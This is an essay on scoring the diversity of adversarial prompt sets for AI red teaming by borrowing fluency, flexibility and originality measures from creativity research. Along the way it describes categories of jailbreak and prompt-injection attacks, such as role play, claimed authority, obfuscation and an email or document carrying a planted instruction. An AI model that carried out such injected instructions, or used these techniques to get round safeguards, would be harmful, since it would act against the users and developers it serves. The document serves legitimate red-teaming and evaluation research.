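# Measuring and eliciting diversity in adversarial prompts with methods from creativity research

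## Adversarial prompt sets and the study of idea generation

Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail. For an AI model, this mostly means writing adversarial prompts, which are inputs meant to make the model produce harmful or forbidden behaviour. Developers collect thousands of these prompts and then have to work out whether they are distinct tests or a few tests reworded many times. Psychologists who study how people come up with ideas have faced much the same question about lists of ideas since the 1950s, and have developed ways to score a list by how many ideas it contains, how varied they are and how rare they are.

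*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red team" to the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted a tabletop war game with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. Cold War analysts at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, kept the colours and gave red to the Soviet Union. The US National Security Agency brought red teams to computer security in the 1980s, and the practice spread to language models after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Majumdar and colleagues think red teaming has lost some of its scope, because most AI red teams now look for flaws in a single model, while earlier red teams questioned the assumptions behind a whole plan. They may well be right, but large prompt sets come from this narrower work.

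### Who writes the prompts, and what for

Many of the first people to attack chatbots did it for fun. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023 from the small circle then active online. Their jobs included penetration tester (someone paid to break into computer systems with permission), artist and inventory keeper at a weed farm. They acted out of curiosity and, to some degree, concern about harm. Companies have since organised the work. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 405 invitations to test one safeguard, some of them sent to full-time bug-bounty hunters, who earn rewards for finding flaws.

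Models increasingly write adversarial prompts. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) collected 228 published exercises and methods for *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, a study of how the wording of instructions changes the outcome. Of these, 38 were manual and 190 were automated. The real share of human work may be larger, because routine manual testing probably gets published less often than new algorithms. Some prompts come from both people and tools. In *PersonaTeaming* (2026), participants further reworked prompts that an automated tool had altered. Here, "generator" means the person, team or model that writes the prompts.

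*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the finished prompts can be used for evaluation and training. To evaluate a model, called the target model, a developer runs the prompts against it and counts the failures. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) paired the harmful answer from each successful attack with a short refusal and trained the target model to prefer the refusal. A collection of prompts that serves either purpose is a harmlessness prompt set.

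A repetitive set of adversarial prompts looks thorough as a test but misses most of the model's weaknesses. When the set is used for training, as Tava points out, the repetition gives the model a narrower range of failures to learn from.

### What an attack success rate leaves out

Red teams usually summarise an exercise with an attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that work or the share of goals met, where a goal is one harmful request. The twenty participants in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) succeeded in 52 of 82 attempts, a rate of 63%. *PersonaTeaming* (2025), an evaluation of automated attacks, also divides successes by attempts. But Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published rates generally give the share of goals met, and that many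 studies count a goal as met if any one of several tries succeeds.

If one success in any number of tries is enough, a request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding within 392 tries, the number used in one published method. Chouldechova and colleagues also took 160 plain requests, without any attack technique, for which an earlier study had reported a 31% success rate from single tries on a Llama 2 model. They sampled fifty answers to each request at a high randomness setting, counted a request as successful if any answer succeeded, and got a success rate of 83%. The two studies judged success differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

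Whichever meaning a team adopts, the calculation does not depend on how the prompts differ from one another. Suppose two sets of 100 prompts each have 60 successes, so both score 60%. In the first set, all 60 successful prompts are rewordings of a single request under a single pretext. In the second, they fall into 30 categories of two prompts each, where a category is a class of prompts that count as the same idea. If the developer repairs one weakness, and the repair stops every prompt in its category, the rate falls to zero on the first set and to 58% on the second.

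Training can push a generator towards the repetitive set. Tava rewarded an attacking model for success alone, through 24 updates, and tracked the variety of its attacks by embedding distance, which measures how different two texts are by comparing the number vectors a language model assigns to them. In three runs, attacks aimed at the same harmful behaviour ended with 63%, 61% and 63% of their original spread, although in two of the runs the spread widened before it shrank. Meanwhile, the share of behaviours that the attacker could elicit at the first try rose by 81, 58 and 77 percentage points. Three runs with one pair of fairly small models are weak evidence for a general rule, and texts can grow more alike without the ideas behind them doing so. Still, the success rate alone would not have shown the loss of variety.

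Attack methods show the same split between success and diversity. *OpenRT* (2026) compares many automated attacks and gives each a diversity score, counting anything above 0.70 as high. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.2, one method with a diversity score of 0.174 succeeded 97.5% of the time, while a method from the high-diversity group succeeded 11% of the time. A few methods produced nearly identical prompts whatever the request.

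### Uses for a brick

The modern study of creativity dates from 1950, when the psychologist J. P. Guilford made it the subject of a presidential address to the American Psychological Association. Guilford distinguished convergent thinking, the search for one right answer, from divergent thinking. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (Haase, Hanel and Pokutta, 2025) defines divergent thinking as the ability to generate multiple, varied and novel ideas in response to an open-ended problem. E. Paul Torrance built on Guilford's work to develop a battery of tests that schools widely adopted.

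The alternate uses task is one of the most common tests of divergent thinking. Macmillan's *Instructions for Guilford's Alternate Uses Task* credits the 1960 version to Guilford, Paul Christensen, Philip Merrifield and Robert Wilson. *Automating creativity assessment with SemDis* (Beaty and Johnson, 2020) describes the usual procedure, in which the tester names a common object and gives the person two or three minutes to think of as many creative and uncommon uses for it as they can. The object is often a brick. In the data behind *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026), 240 people gave 1,739 uses for a brick, a little over seven each on average.

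Psychologists then score the list. Fluency is the number of valid, non-duplicate ideas, and flexibility is the number of categories those ideas fall into. Originality is either how rare an idea is in a comparison group's answers or how original judges rate it. Beaty and Johnson had four raters score each answer from 1 to 5. Some researchers also score elaboration, the amount of detail.

Suppose one person gives the six answers below, and 100 other people have done the same task. The numbers are invented. *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024) defines originality as the share of other participants who did not have the idea, and the last column uses that definition.

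| Answer | Category | Others with the same idea | Originality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a wall | Building | 80 | 0.20 |
| Put up a brick wall | (duplicate, not scored) | – | – |
| Build a barbecue | Building | 30 | 0.70 |
| Prop a door open | Weight | 45 | 0.55 |
| Hold down a tarpaulin | Weight | 20 | 0.80 |
| Grind it up for red pigment | Raw material | 2 | 0.98 |

The list has a fluency of five, a flexibility of three and an average originality of about 0.65. Someone who answers with a wall, a shed, a chimney, a bridge, a kiln, a well and a church gets a fluency of seven but a flexibility of one, because all seven are structures. Many red teams have similar prompt sets, with many prompts in very few categories.

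Psychologists mostly use these numbers to learn about a person. *Introducing multiplex semantic networks as multifaceted representations of creative associative knowledge* (2026), for instance, treats flexibility as a capacity to shift between conceptual categories. Researchers have long disputed whether a task as short as listing uses for a brick can reveal so much. Beaty and Johnson cite several studies that found moderate to large correlations between scores on the task and creative achievement in the arts and sciences. Haase and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that puts the average correlation between divergent thinking and other creativity-related measures at 0.27, and they warn against treating the two as the same. Most of this dispute doesn't affect a red team, which needs an accurate description of a list of prompts. The description can be accurate even if the list is a poor measure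 of its writer's talent.

### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

Writing adversarial prompts is open-ended, like the brick task, which asks for uses of a brick. For example, Feffer and colleagues quote Anthropic's instruction to its red-teamers in a 2022 exercise to "make the AI behave badly".

Large numbers of prompts are also easy to produce, for people as well as for models. Tava's three runs produced 110,592 training attacks. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) reports on a public contest to find innocent-looking prompts that lead image generators to produce unsafe pictures. Of the 214 people who tried it, half entered seven prompts or fewer. One entered 7,161 and supplied about 37% of all the final submissions. The organisers kept only a random sample of that person's work in their analyses, because otherwise the results would have largely reflected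 one entrant's habits.

Rare ideas matter because they can reveal attacks that a developer testing only known types would have no reason to look for. Adversarial Nibbler gave entrants a list of known attack types to tick, and in 56% of submissions they ticked either "other" or no concrete attack. When Quaye and colleagues read the free-text explanations, they found two classes of strategy missing from the list: wordplay, and the exploitation of gaps in a model's knowledge of religion, culture or history. Originality scores do not measure harm, however, and an attack that only one person in a hundred thinks of may be practically harmless.

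An adversarial prompt is easier to evaluate than an idea from a creativity test, because a red team can run it and find out in seconds whether it makes the target model misbehave. No experiment can settle whether ground brick is a good use of a brick, so psychologists rely on rarity or judges. The red team's advantage is limited, though, because someone still has to decide what counts as misbehaviour. Entrants in Adversarial Nibbler marked 407 of their images as showing stereotypes or bias, but across all the submissions, two or more of the five professional raters saw a stereotype in only 22. Automated judges also make errors. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two models and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from both. The measured success rates are nevertheless 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistake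 on each model.

The target model also changes, often in response to the prompts that broke it, whereas a brick is the same object in 2026 as it was in 1960. Tava's target went through 12 rounds of retraining in each run. Inie and colleagues describe how developers trying to close the gaps used the jailbreaks that hobbyists posted online. A prompt that works on one version of the model may therefore fail on a later one, but its category stays the same. It can make sense to keep a prompt that no longer works, because the next version may have the old weakness again.

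The deepest difference, I would say if forced to rank them, lies in what the scores are for.

Creativity tests are designed to rank people, whereas an adversarial prompt set is meant to cover the whole space of failures. To rank people fairly, a psychologist gives everyone the same few minutes, and it does no harm if they all miss some use of a brick. A red team has no reason to stop while it is still finding new kinds of failure, and it does matter if everyone misses one. Originality is also a poor measure of coverage, because a set made up entirely of rare attacks would score very well on it and leave the obvious attacks untested. A missing common category is as much a gap in coverage as a missing rare one, and probably a more urgent one, since more people will run into it.

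### How far the two fields have met

Nine searches of the preprint server arXiv found no study that scores red-team prompts for fluency, flexibility and originality together. The searches did not cover PubMed or the wider web, so such a study may exist elsewhere.

The scoring system of Adversarial Nibbler comes closest to the way psychologists score creativity. Each entrant earned up to one point per submission, depending on how many of the five raters found the prompt safe and the image unsafe, and the sum works roughly like a fluency score. Quaye and colleagues then multiplied this sum by a "creativity score" made up of bonuses. Entrants near the top for the number of attack types, harm types or targeted identity groups got 0.05 for each, which is in effect a measure of flexibility. Entrants whose prompts were unusually far apart in meaning got 0.1, and another 0.1 if the same was true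 of their plain-language rewrites of those prompts. The largest bonus, 0.5, went to entrants with fewer than 5% near-duplicates. The system doesn't measure originality in the psychologists' sense, because the distances compare an entrant's prompts only with one another. An entrant who submitted the same varied set as everyone else would have lost no points.

Other work connects the two fields more loosely. Feffer and colleagues draw on creativity research for their hypotheses about instructions, but they measure attack success. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) applies findings on group brainstorming to lists of AI risks, not to prompts. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) describes a student hacking contest in which "creativity" counted for 30% of the marks in 2023 and 50% in 2025. Teams earned these marks for the novelty and effectiveness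 of their prompting strategies and AI agent workflows. Tests from creativity research have also been given to language models themselves, as when Haase and colleagues gave them the alternate uses task.

Red-teaming researchers have developed their own measures of variety. According to *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025), most rely on overlap in wording or on embedding distance, and a generator that maximises embedding distance does not necessarily produce different styles of attack or different kinds of harm. A flexibility score measures those differences directly by counting categories, provided that people can agree on which prompts belong in the same category.

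## Deciding which prompts count as the same idea

Suppose a red team has three prompts. Two ask for help with fraud, one through role play and the other through a claim of authority. The third asks for dangerous medical advice, also through role play. Sorting them by harm topic gives two categories. Sorting them by approach, the general way a prompt tries to work, also gives two, but groups the medical prompt with the role-play fraud prompt. Sorting by both topic and approach gives three. The flexibility score is therefore two or three, depending on how the team decides to sort the prompts before counting.

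Psychologists usually decide in advance which responses count as the same idea, by listing categories for each task. *Is Flexibility More than Fluency and Originality?* (Weiss and Wilhelm, 2022) finds this method in both early and current flexibility tests. Adversarial prompts have no agreed list of categories. *SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) compares 44 published ways of sorting attacks and finds that no two categorize the construction of attacks in the same way.

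### Topic, approach, user and situation

Sorting prompts by harm topic shows a developer which of its rules the set has tested. Sorting by approach is more useful for fixing the model because, as *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* points out, attackers can usually reuse an approach across topics. A team can also sort by the kind of user a prompt portrays, such as a nurse or a teenager, to see whether the model is easier to mislead when it seems to be talking to certain people.

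Sometimes the text of a prompt is not enough to classify it. A prompt injection is text that overrides the instructions a model has from its developer or user, and attackers often plant it in an email or web page that the model will read. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that contains a request to send a report to some address. Sending the report is legitimate if the user asked the model to carry out the document's instructions, but if the user asked for a summary, the attack has succeeded. Chang and colleagues therefore label the injected text together with the user's task and the surrounding system, along nine dimensions with two options each. That allows up to 512 combinations, so even thousands of prompts can miss some. Across nine existing benchmarks, 13% of the possible pairs of options never occurred.

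Chang and colleagues include a dimension only if changing it affects which defences work. Most red teams could use a similar rule. A category is most useful to a developer when one fix is likely to stop every prompt in it, so prompts that need different fixes belong in different categories even if they read similarly.

The names researchers give their attacks are a poor guide to which attacks are the same. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,366 mentions of attacks from security papers and merged the variants into 2,521 distinct attacks, one of which had 29 names.

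### A grid of harm topics and attack styles

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* sorts prompts into a grid that crosses 14 harm topics, such as defamation, privacy and elections, with 11 attack styles, such as slang, role play and emotional manipulation. The topics come from Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies unsafe content. Each of the 154 cells pairs one topic with one style, and category coverage is the share of cells that a prompt set reaches. The researchers also use the grid to steer a generator towards empty cells, but it works just as well for sorting existing prompts.

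Llama Guard assigns each prompt one topic, and a general-purpose model assigns it one style. The second model must choose from eleven styles and cannot answer "none of these". A prompt that mixes role play with misspellings is therefore counted under only one style, and a prompt with an entirely new style is counted under an existing one. Ten of the styles resemble those of an earlier method. The researchers added the eleventh, the plain request, without which the model would have had to classify every undisguised prompt as some kind of disguise.

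Llama Guard takes the target model's answer as input along with the prompt, so the topic label partly describes the answer. This may be why the same starting prompts reached 11%, 12% and 13% of the cells against three different target models.

The cells are also uneven in size. The topic of non-violent crimes covers fraud, theft, drugs and hacking, while elections has a topic to itself. Slang, misspellings and uncommon dialects count as three styles, although all of them mainly disguise the wording. The researchers acknowledge that a different list of styles could change the scores, and leave testing how much to future work.

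### PIAtlas: six ways to build an injection

Damianakis and Psounis propose PIAtlas, a scheme that sorts prompt injections only by how the text is built, and not by the attacker's goal, the channel through which the text arrives or the method used to find it. To derive the scheme, they held the attacker's request fixed and asked what else in the text an attacker could change to make the model comply. They identified six parts, each of which defines a class. Each class is divided into techniques and then sub-techniques.

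| Class | What the attacker changes | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Manipulation | The instruction itself | 7 | 26 |
| Structural Spoofing | The apparent source of the text | 5 | 14 |
| Obfuscation | How legible the text is to inspection | 8 | 29 |
| Social Engineering | The reason to comply | 7 | 32 |
| Scenario Framing | The situation or role in which the model acts | 4 | 13 |
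| Output Coercion | The form of the response | 3 | 18 |

The table adds up to 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. The original list has 131 sub-techniques, but *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), which describes an automated red-teaming method built on the scheme, added an entry for a technique that had no sub-techniques.

Written rules settle the borderline cases. A prompt belongs to Social Engineering if its writer claims a role, such as the user's boss, and to Scenario Framing if its writer gives the model a role. The choice of six classes is a judgement, and Damianakis and Psounis say that merging these two would also make sense. To support their choice, they went through the 1,488 categories of the 44 earlier schemes. They matched 779 to at least one class, judged that the rest described other things, such as goals or delivery, and found none that needed a seventh class. This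 evidence is only moderately good because they did the matching themselves.

PIAtlas also exposes a limit of the topic-by-style grid. Going by the definitions in the two papers, the grid's eleven styles fit into only four of the six classes. Five styles disguise the wording, three change the scenario, two supply a reason to comply, and one is the plain request. None imitates a trusted source (Structural Spoofing) or dictates the form of the response (Output Coercion), so a red team could fill all 154 cells without trying either class of attack. However, the two schemes were designed for slightly different prompts, because PIAtlas excludes attacks that have no developer's or user's instructions to override.

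### Finer categories raise the score

Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,663 attack templates, which are reusable prompts with a slot for the attacker's request. The templates use all six classes and 33 of the 34 techniques. Most combine several, which gives 41 distinct combinations of classes and 631 of techniques. The collection's flexibility is therefore 6, 33, 41 or 631, depending on what counts as a category.

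The choice matters most when a team compares two sets of different sizes. In the following invented example, four people and one model wrote prompts for the same target, and the team sorted the prompts by their combination of topic and approach.

| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 40 | 200 |
| Categories | 13 | 7 |
| Prompts in each category | 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 2, 2, and six categories with 1 each | 90, 60, 30, 12, 5, 2, 1 |
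| Categories missing from the other set | 8 | 2 |

The people's prompts fall into 13 categories and the model's into 7. Five of these are shared, so the two sets cover 15 in total. By this count the people are more flexible. But suppose the team decides that the kind of user portrayed also matters, and this splits the model's category of 90 prompts into ten. The model's flexibility rises to 16 with no new prompts. The new distinction may split some of the people's categories too, but they have only 40 prompts to divide. If the team kept splitting until every prompt had its own category, the people would score 40 and the model 200, and flexibility would be the same as fluency.

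Creativity tests come close to this even with ordinary categories. Weiss and Wilhelm cite studies that scored fluency and flexibility from the same answers and found correlations of 0.86 and 0.98 between the two scores. Their own study of 409 adults measured fluency and flexibility with separate tasks, and fluency and originality together still accounted for 61% of the variation in flexibility. A flexibility score that follows fluency so closely adds little to a count of the prompts.

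Very coarse categories have the opposite fault: they can hide differences in variety. In one of the *AUTOPI* experiments, three automated attackers looked equally varied because each succeeded with all six classes, but they succeeded with 31, 22 and 21 techniques. A red team can guard against both faults by reporting a coarse and a fine count, and by choosing the two levels before it sees which set looks more varied under them.

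### Fixed lists and clusters

The great advantage of fixing the categories beforehand is that empty ones can show what is missing. Iyer and colleagues sorted attacks into a grid of four targets by six techniques and found that three major benchmarks together covered at most 6 of the 24 cells. Categories drawn from the prompts themselves are never empty, so finding gaps with them requires estimating the unseen categories statistically.

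But a fixed list hides ideas that nobody anticipated when it was written, such as the two strategies missing from Adversarial Nibbler's list. Even a very long list has this problem. Iyer and colleagues' scheme has 507 categories at its finest level, and 60 of them became catch-alls for ten or more distinct techniques each, with 126 in the largest. In the invented example, suppose the list lacks three of the six categories in which people wrote only one prompt. People's flexibility then drops from 13 to 10, or to 11 if "other" counts as a category, and the ideas that disappear are among their rarest.

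Alternatively, a program can group similar prompts into clusters. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a dataset from a prompt-injection contest, contains 208,095 distinct prompts, which the researchers sorted into 500 clusters by wording. They used k-means, which produces as many clusters as the analyst asks for, so the number of clusters doesn't measure how many ideas the contestants had.

Some methods set the number of clusters automatically, but the result still depends on how many prompts there are. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), one setting of an automated attack produced 14 clusters of successful requests. A second setting had more successes and produced 24 clusters, but these were finer and covered about the same range of harms. Each cluster also had to contain at least 15 prompts. In the invented example, the people's largest category has only eight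 prompts, so clustering their set alone under that rule could not recover any of their 13 categories.

Clusters may also reflect who wrote the prompts more than how the prompts work. Damianakis and Psounis clustered their templates with an embedding model instructed to represent rhetorical strategy and ignore topic. The instruction raised the clusters' match with PIAtlas from 0.36 to 0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But in a simpler map with ten clusters, two templates with identical techniques but from different benchmarks shared a cluster only 0.3% of the time, compared with 15% for random pairs. Each benchmark had its own writing style, and the clusters followed those styles. People and models also tend to write differently, so clustering their prompts together could well group them by writer and make their ideas seem to overlap less than they do.

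Most red teams would probably do best to start from a fixed list, label prompts that don't fit as "other", read those prompts, add the missing categories, and then relabel every set with the longer list. Damianakis and Psounis add a class only if it appears in at least three independent sources. That rule is reasonable for a scheme many people share, but too strict for a team that wants to notice a new kind of attack the first time someone tries it.

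### Labelling the prompts

Labellers should record the technique a prompt actually uses, even if its writer intended a different one. In *AUTOPI*, a model was asked to write each injection using a named sub-technique, and labellers then read the successful ones without knowing which sub-technique had been requested. Only 73% showed the requested sub-technique, and 85% showed the requested class. A team that labels prompts by what it requested will credit its generator with categories that the prompts don't belong to.

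Many prompts need more than one label. The median template in PIAtlas combines two classes and three techniques, and a single label would miss most of these. But allowing several labels favours prompts that combine many techniques. In a comparison of eight successful injections per attacker, one rival of AUTOPI used about 17 techniques, compared with about 9 for AUTOPI. The rival's injections carried around five technique labels each, while AUTOPI's carried fewer than two. It helps to report the average number of labels per prompt alongside the number of techniques.

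Labellers also should not know who or what wrote each prompt. Someone who expects people to be more inventive than models may find more categories in the people's prompts. Damianakis and Psounis had a particular reason to hide the source, because they were scoring their own attacker with the scheme that had guided it.

The team then needs to check that different labellers give the same labels. Simple percentages can mislead, because two labellers will often agree by luck if one label fits nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

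κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of prompts on which the two labellers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Damianakis and Psounis used a language model to label their attacks and compared its labels with one author's on 300 of them. For Instruction Manipulation, the labels agreed on 99.7% of the attacks. The model applied that label to 293 attacks and the author to 294, so chance agreement is (293/300 × 294/300) + (7/300 × 6/300), or about 0.96, and kappa is 0.92. For Obfuscation, the labels agreed on only 95.3%, but kappa is almost as high, at 0.90, because the model and the author each applied the label to about a third of the attacks, which makes chance agreement only 0.54.

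These values are high, but they compare one model with one person, and a second person might have disagreed with both. In *AUTOPI* the three labellers were separate runs of the same model, so their agreement mainly shows that the model is consistent. Iyer and colleagues had annotators label 115 attacks twice and got a kappa of 0.70 on their finest categories. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* ran a harder test by relabelling the attack styles with a different model. Its method's combined score for harm and coverage fell by 2% to 10% but stayed ahead of the two rival methods that were rechecked.

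Labellers agree less as categories get finer. The labels of two AUTOPI labellers overlapped by an average of 96% for classes, 90% for techniques and 84% for sub-techniques. In the check on 300 attacks, the model and the author chose identical classes for 87% of attacks, but identical techniques for only 56%. Some of the 631 combinations of techniques are therefore probably labelling errors, since one wrong label can create a combination that no prompt actually has. A team that wants fine categories should use the finest level at which its labellers still agree.

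## Scoring a set for number, variety and rarity

Once a team has sorted its prompts into categories, it can score the set for number and variety with a few lines of arithmetic. The table below does this for the people's and the model's prompts in the invented example. Let N be the number of valid, non-duplicate prompts in a set, K the number of categories they fall into, and nᵢ the number of prompts in category i. Then:

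Fluency = N

Flexibility = K

Effective number of categories = 1 / Σ(nᵢ/N)²

| Score | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 40 | 200 |
| Flexibility | 13 | 7 |
| Effective number of categories | 7.8 | 3.1 |
| Categories missing from the other set | 8 | 2 |

The effective number reflects how evenly the prompts spread over the categories. For the people, the squares of the category sizes (8², 7², 6² and so on) add up to 204. Dividing by 40², or 1,600, gives 0.1275, and the effective number is one over that, or 7.8. For the model, 12,774 / 40,000 = 0.319, which gives an effective number of 3.1. If a prompt is drawn at random and put back before a second draw, the chance that both draws come from the same category is 13% for the people's set and 32% for the model's. A set spread evenly over K categories has an effective number of K, so the model's set, with three quarters of its prompts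 in two categories, is about as varied as one with three equal categories.

The effective number is harder to inflate than flexibility. Suppose a labeller takes nine unusual prompts out of the model's largest category, which has 90, and gives each its own category. Flexibility rises from 7 to 16, but the effective number rises only from 3.1 to 3.6. Splitting all 90 prompts into ten equal categories would raise the effective number to 7.3, though, so it still depends on how the prompts are labelled.

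However, small categories hardly affect the effective number. If the model's two smallest categories disappeared, flexibility would fall from 7 to 5, but the effective number would fall only from 3.13 to 3.04. A developer worried about rare failures would want to know about that loss, so both scores are worth reporting.

Neither score measures how much two sets overlap. Two sets with a flexibility of 10 might share all ten categories or none. In the example, adding the people's prompts to the model's would raise the number of categories from 7 to 15, while adding the model's to the people's would raise it only from 13 to 15. This may be the most useful comparison in the table for a team deciding what to pay for next.

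### Which prompts count

All these scores depend on which prompts the team accepts as valid. Reiter-Palmon, Forthmann and Barbot (2019), in *Scoring divergent thinking tests*, say that anyone scoring a creativity test has to decide, among other things, whether responses are adequate. Their supplement, *Scoring of Divergent Thinking Tests*, works through 13 hypothetical uses for a cardboard box and rejects two, which leaves a fluency of 11. Growing vegetables in the box repeats an earlier answer, "flowerpot", and feeding the box to your car is not an adequate use. Kleinkorres, Forthmann and Holling (2021), in *An Experimental Approach to Investigate the Involvement of Cognitive Load*, dropped two participants entirely because they gave so many nonsensical answers.

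Psychologists want ideas to be appropriate as well as new, since nonsense can also be new. Beaty and Johnson describe an experiment that measured how far people's answers were from a cue in meaning. The answers were closest when people had to give common responses and furthest when they had to give random ones. When people were asked to be creative, their answers fell in between, because they kept them sensible without being told to.

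For an adversarial prompt, the nearest equivalent of appropriateness is relevance. A prompt is relevant if it is a plausible attempt to cause the harm the team is testing for. A team can also set a stricter standard than most creativity tests do, and count only the prompts that made the target model misbehave. *Scoring Originality in Mathematical Problem-Solving* used a similar standard, giving students one fluency point for each correct solution and none for incorrect ones.

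Unlike the correctness of a solution, however, a prompt's success depends on the target. In *AutoRed*, Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) describe an automated method for writing prompts from the viewpoint of invented people. They trained a model to predict how many of six small target models a prompt would defeat, and put the 820 prompts with the top score into a "hard" set. On larger models, these prompts drew harmful answers 84% of the time from DeepSeek's chat model and 44% of the time from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If only successes counted, the set's fluency would be about 687 against DeepSeek's model and 357 against Claude.

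Requiring success also lowers flexibility, more for some sets than for others. Suppose that each prompt in the invented example independently has a 60% chance of success. A category with one prompt then has a 40% chance of dropping out of the count, while a category with five has a 1% chance. On average, the people's flexibility falls from 13 to about 10.2 and the model's from 7 to about 6.4. The people lose more only because they wrote fewer prompts per category.

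To describe what a set of prompts tests, a team should therefore count the relevant prompts and report success separately. To report how many kinds of failure it has found, it should count only prompts that are both relevant and successful. Success alone is not enough, because a prompt meant to elicit help with fraud may instead produce a stereotype, which doesn't show whether the model would help with fraud.

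### Rival ways to score originality

The brick example used the simplest originality score, 1 − f, where f is the share of the comparison group that had the same idea. Psychologists also use several cruder or more subjective scores. The cardboard box example, which assumes a group of 143 people, shows how these scores differ.

Uniqueness scoring gives a point to an idea that nobody else in the group had. Three of the eleven valid answers qualify: a sieve, a basketball hoop and a tool for measuring a room. But the score depends on the size of the group. Someone whose idea is unique among 143 people may well share it with someone else among 1,430, and would then lose the point for the same answer.

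A fixed threshold partly solves this problem. If an idea must come from fewer than 5% of the group, seven of the eleven answers qualify. But two of them, the lampshade and the plate, each came from seven people (4.9% of the group), and an eighth person giving either answer would have disqualified it. One older system softens the cut-off by awarding one point to an idea given by less than 15% of the group, two points below 5%, three below 3% and four below 1%, which gives this list 23 points.

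Estimating rarity reliably takes a large sample. According to the supplement, if 2% of a sample gave some answer, researchers need at least 200 people in the sample to be confident that the true share is below 5%. To have an 80% chance of reaching that conclusion, they need 259. Forthmann, Paek and colleagues (2020), in *Scrutinizing the basis of originality in divergent thinking tests*, found that rarity estimates from typical samples of 100 to 200 people are unacceptably imprecise, particularly for highly original answers.

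Few red teams have 259 members, and the invented example has only five generators. A category used by just one of them is still used by 20%, so no category can count as rare under a 5% threshold. Counting prompts instead of generators doesn't help much, because the model wrote 200 of the 240 prompts and its output would largely determine what counts as common. A large collection of earlier prompts, sorted into the same categories, would be a better comparison group.

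Judges can rate originality without a comparison group. Psychologists give them only loose guidance, such as looking for ideas that are uncommon, remote or clever. Ratings can separate ideas that are equally rare. In the box example, a sled and a sailing boat each come from 2.8% of people, but the hypothetical judges give the sled 4 out of 5 and the boat 2. Real judges don't always agree, and Beaty and Johnson point out that they are often undergraduates who get tired after scoring thousands of answers. However, *Automated Graphic Divergent Thinking Assessment* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of uses for a brick in which two or three raters were enough for consistent scores.

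Judges of adversarial prompts would need to know the field, because a person who has never seen a role-play attack may find a very ordinary one ingenious. But scoring by frequency also requires human judgement. Silvia, Winterstein and Willse (2008) point out in *Rejoinder* that someone still has to decide whether a brick path and a brick sidewalk are the same idea.

Silvia and others had proposed another method earlier in that exchange, in which people pick their own two best ideas and the score is the average of judges' ratings of those two. In the box example, the person picks the flowerpot, rated 3, and the measuring tool, rated 5. The score is 4.0, compared with an average of 2.9 for all eleven answers. Most of the other methods give higher originality scores to people with more ideas, and this one was meant to fix that.

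### Why longer lists look more original

Originality scores often add up the points for every idea on a list. The total is then

Summed originality = N × average originality

and it goes up with every idea, however dull. Suppose that the people's prompts in the invented example have an average originality of 0.9 and the model's only 0.5. The totals are 36 for the people and 100 for the model. The model wins by nearly three to one with much less original prompts.

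Counting only rare ideas has the same flaw. If each prompt has a 2% chance of being rare enough to earn a point, a set of 40 has a 55% chance of earning at least one, and a set of 200 has a 98% chance. Silvia and colleagues make this argument against thresholds of 5% and 10%. They also report a median correlation of 0.88 between originality and fluency in the 2008 norms for Torrance's verbal tests. They argue that a correlation this high makes the two scores interchangeable, and that it is folly to treat them as different abilities.

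Averaging removes the automatic advantage of a long list. In the example, it restores the right order, 0.9 to 0.5. But an average can fall when a set gets better. If the people added 40 obvious prompts with an originality of 0.3 each, their average would drop to 0.6, even though the set would keep all its earlier prompts and also test the obvious attacks. An average is useful for measuring how original a generator's typical prompt is, but it is a poor target for someone building a test.

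Scoring only the best few ideas avoids that penalty, since extra dull ideas make no difference. Silvia and colleagues found that these scores had only modest correlations with fluency, some of them negative. But they use less information. Forthmann, Karwowski and Beaty, in *Don’t Throw the “Bad” Ideas Away!*, cite a study in which scores based on all of a person's ideas had a reliability of 0.87, where 1 means perfectly consistent measurement, compared with below 0.60 for scores based on the single best idea.

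Forthmann and his co-authors recovered some of the lost information by ranking each person's ideas from most to least original, numbering the ranks 0, 1, 2 and so on, and fitting a line to the originality scores. The line's height at rank 0 estimates how original the person's best idea is, and all their other ideas help determine the line's position. In two datasets, this method could measure people's best ideas more precisely than ordinary averages measured their typical ones. A simpler option is to score a few more ideas. Saretzki, Andrae and colleagues tested 300 people and concluded that decent reliability takes at least three ideas (*Investigation of response aggregation methods in divergent thinking assessments*, 2025).

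Best-few scoring works less well when one list is five times as long as the other. The best of 200 draws tends to beat the best of 40, even if both come from the same distribution. For scores that follow a bell curve, the expected maximum is about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean for 200 draws and 2.2 for 40. People taking a creativity test rarely differ this much in how many ideas they produce, but a person and a model easily can.

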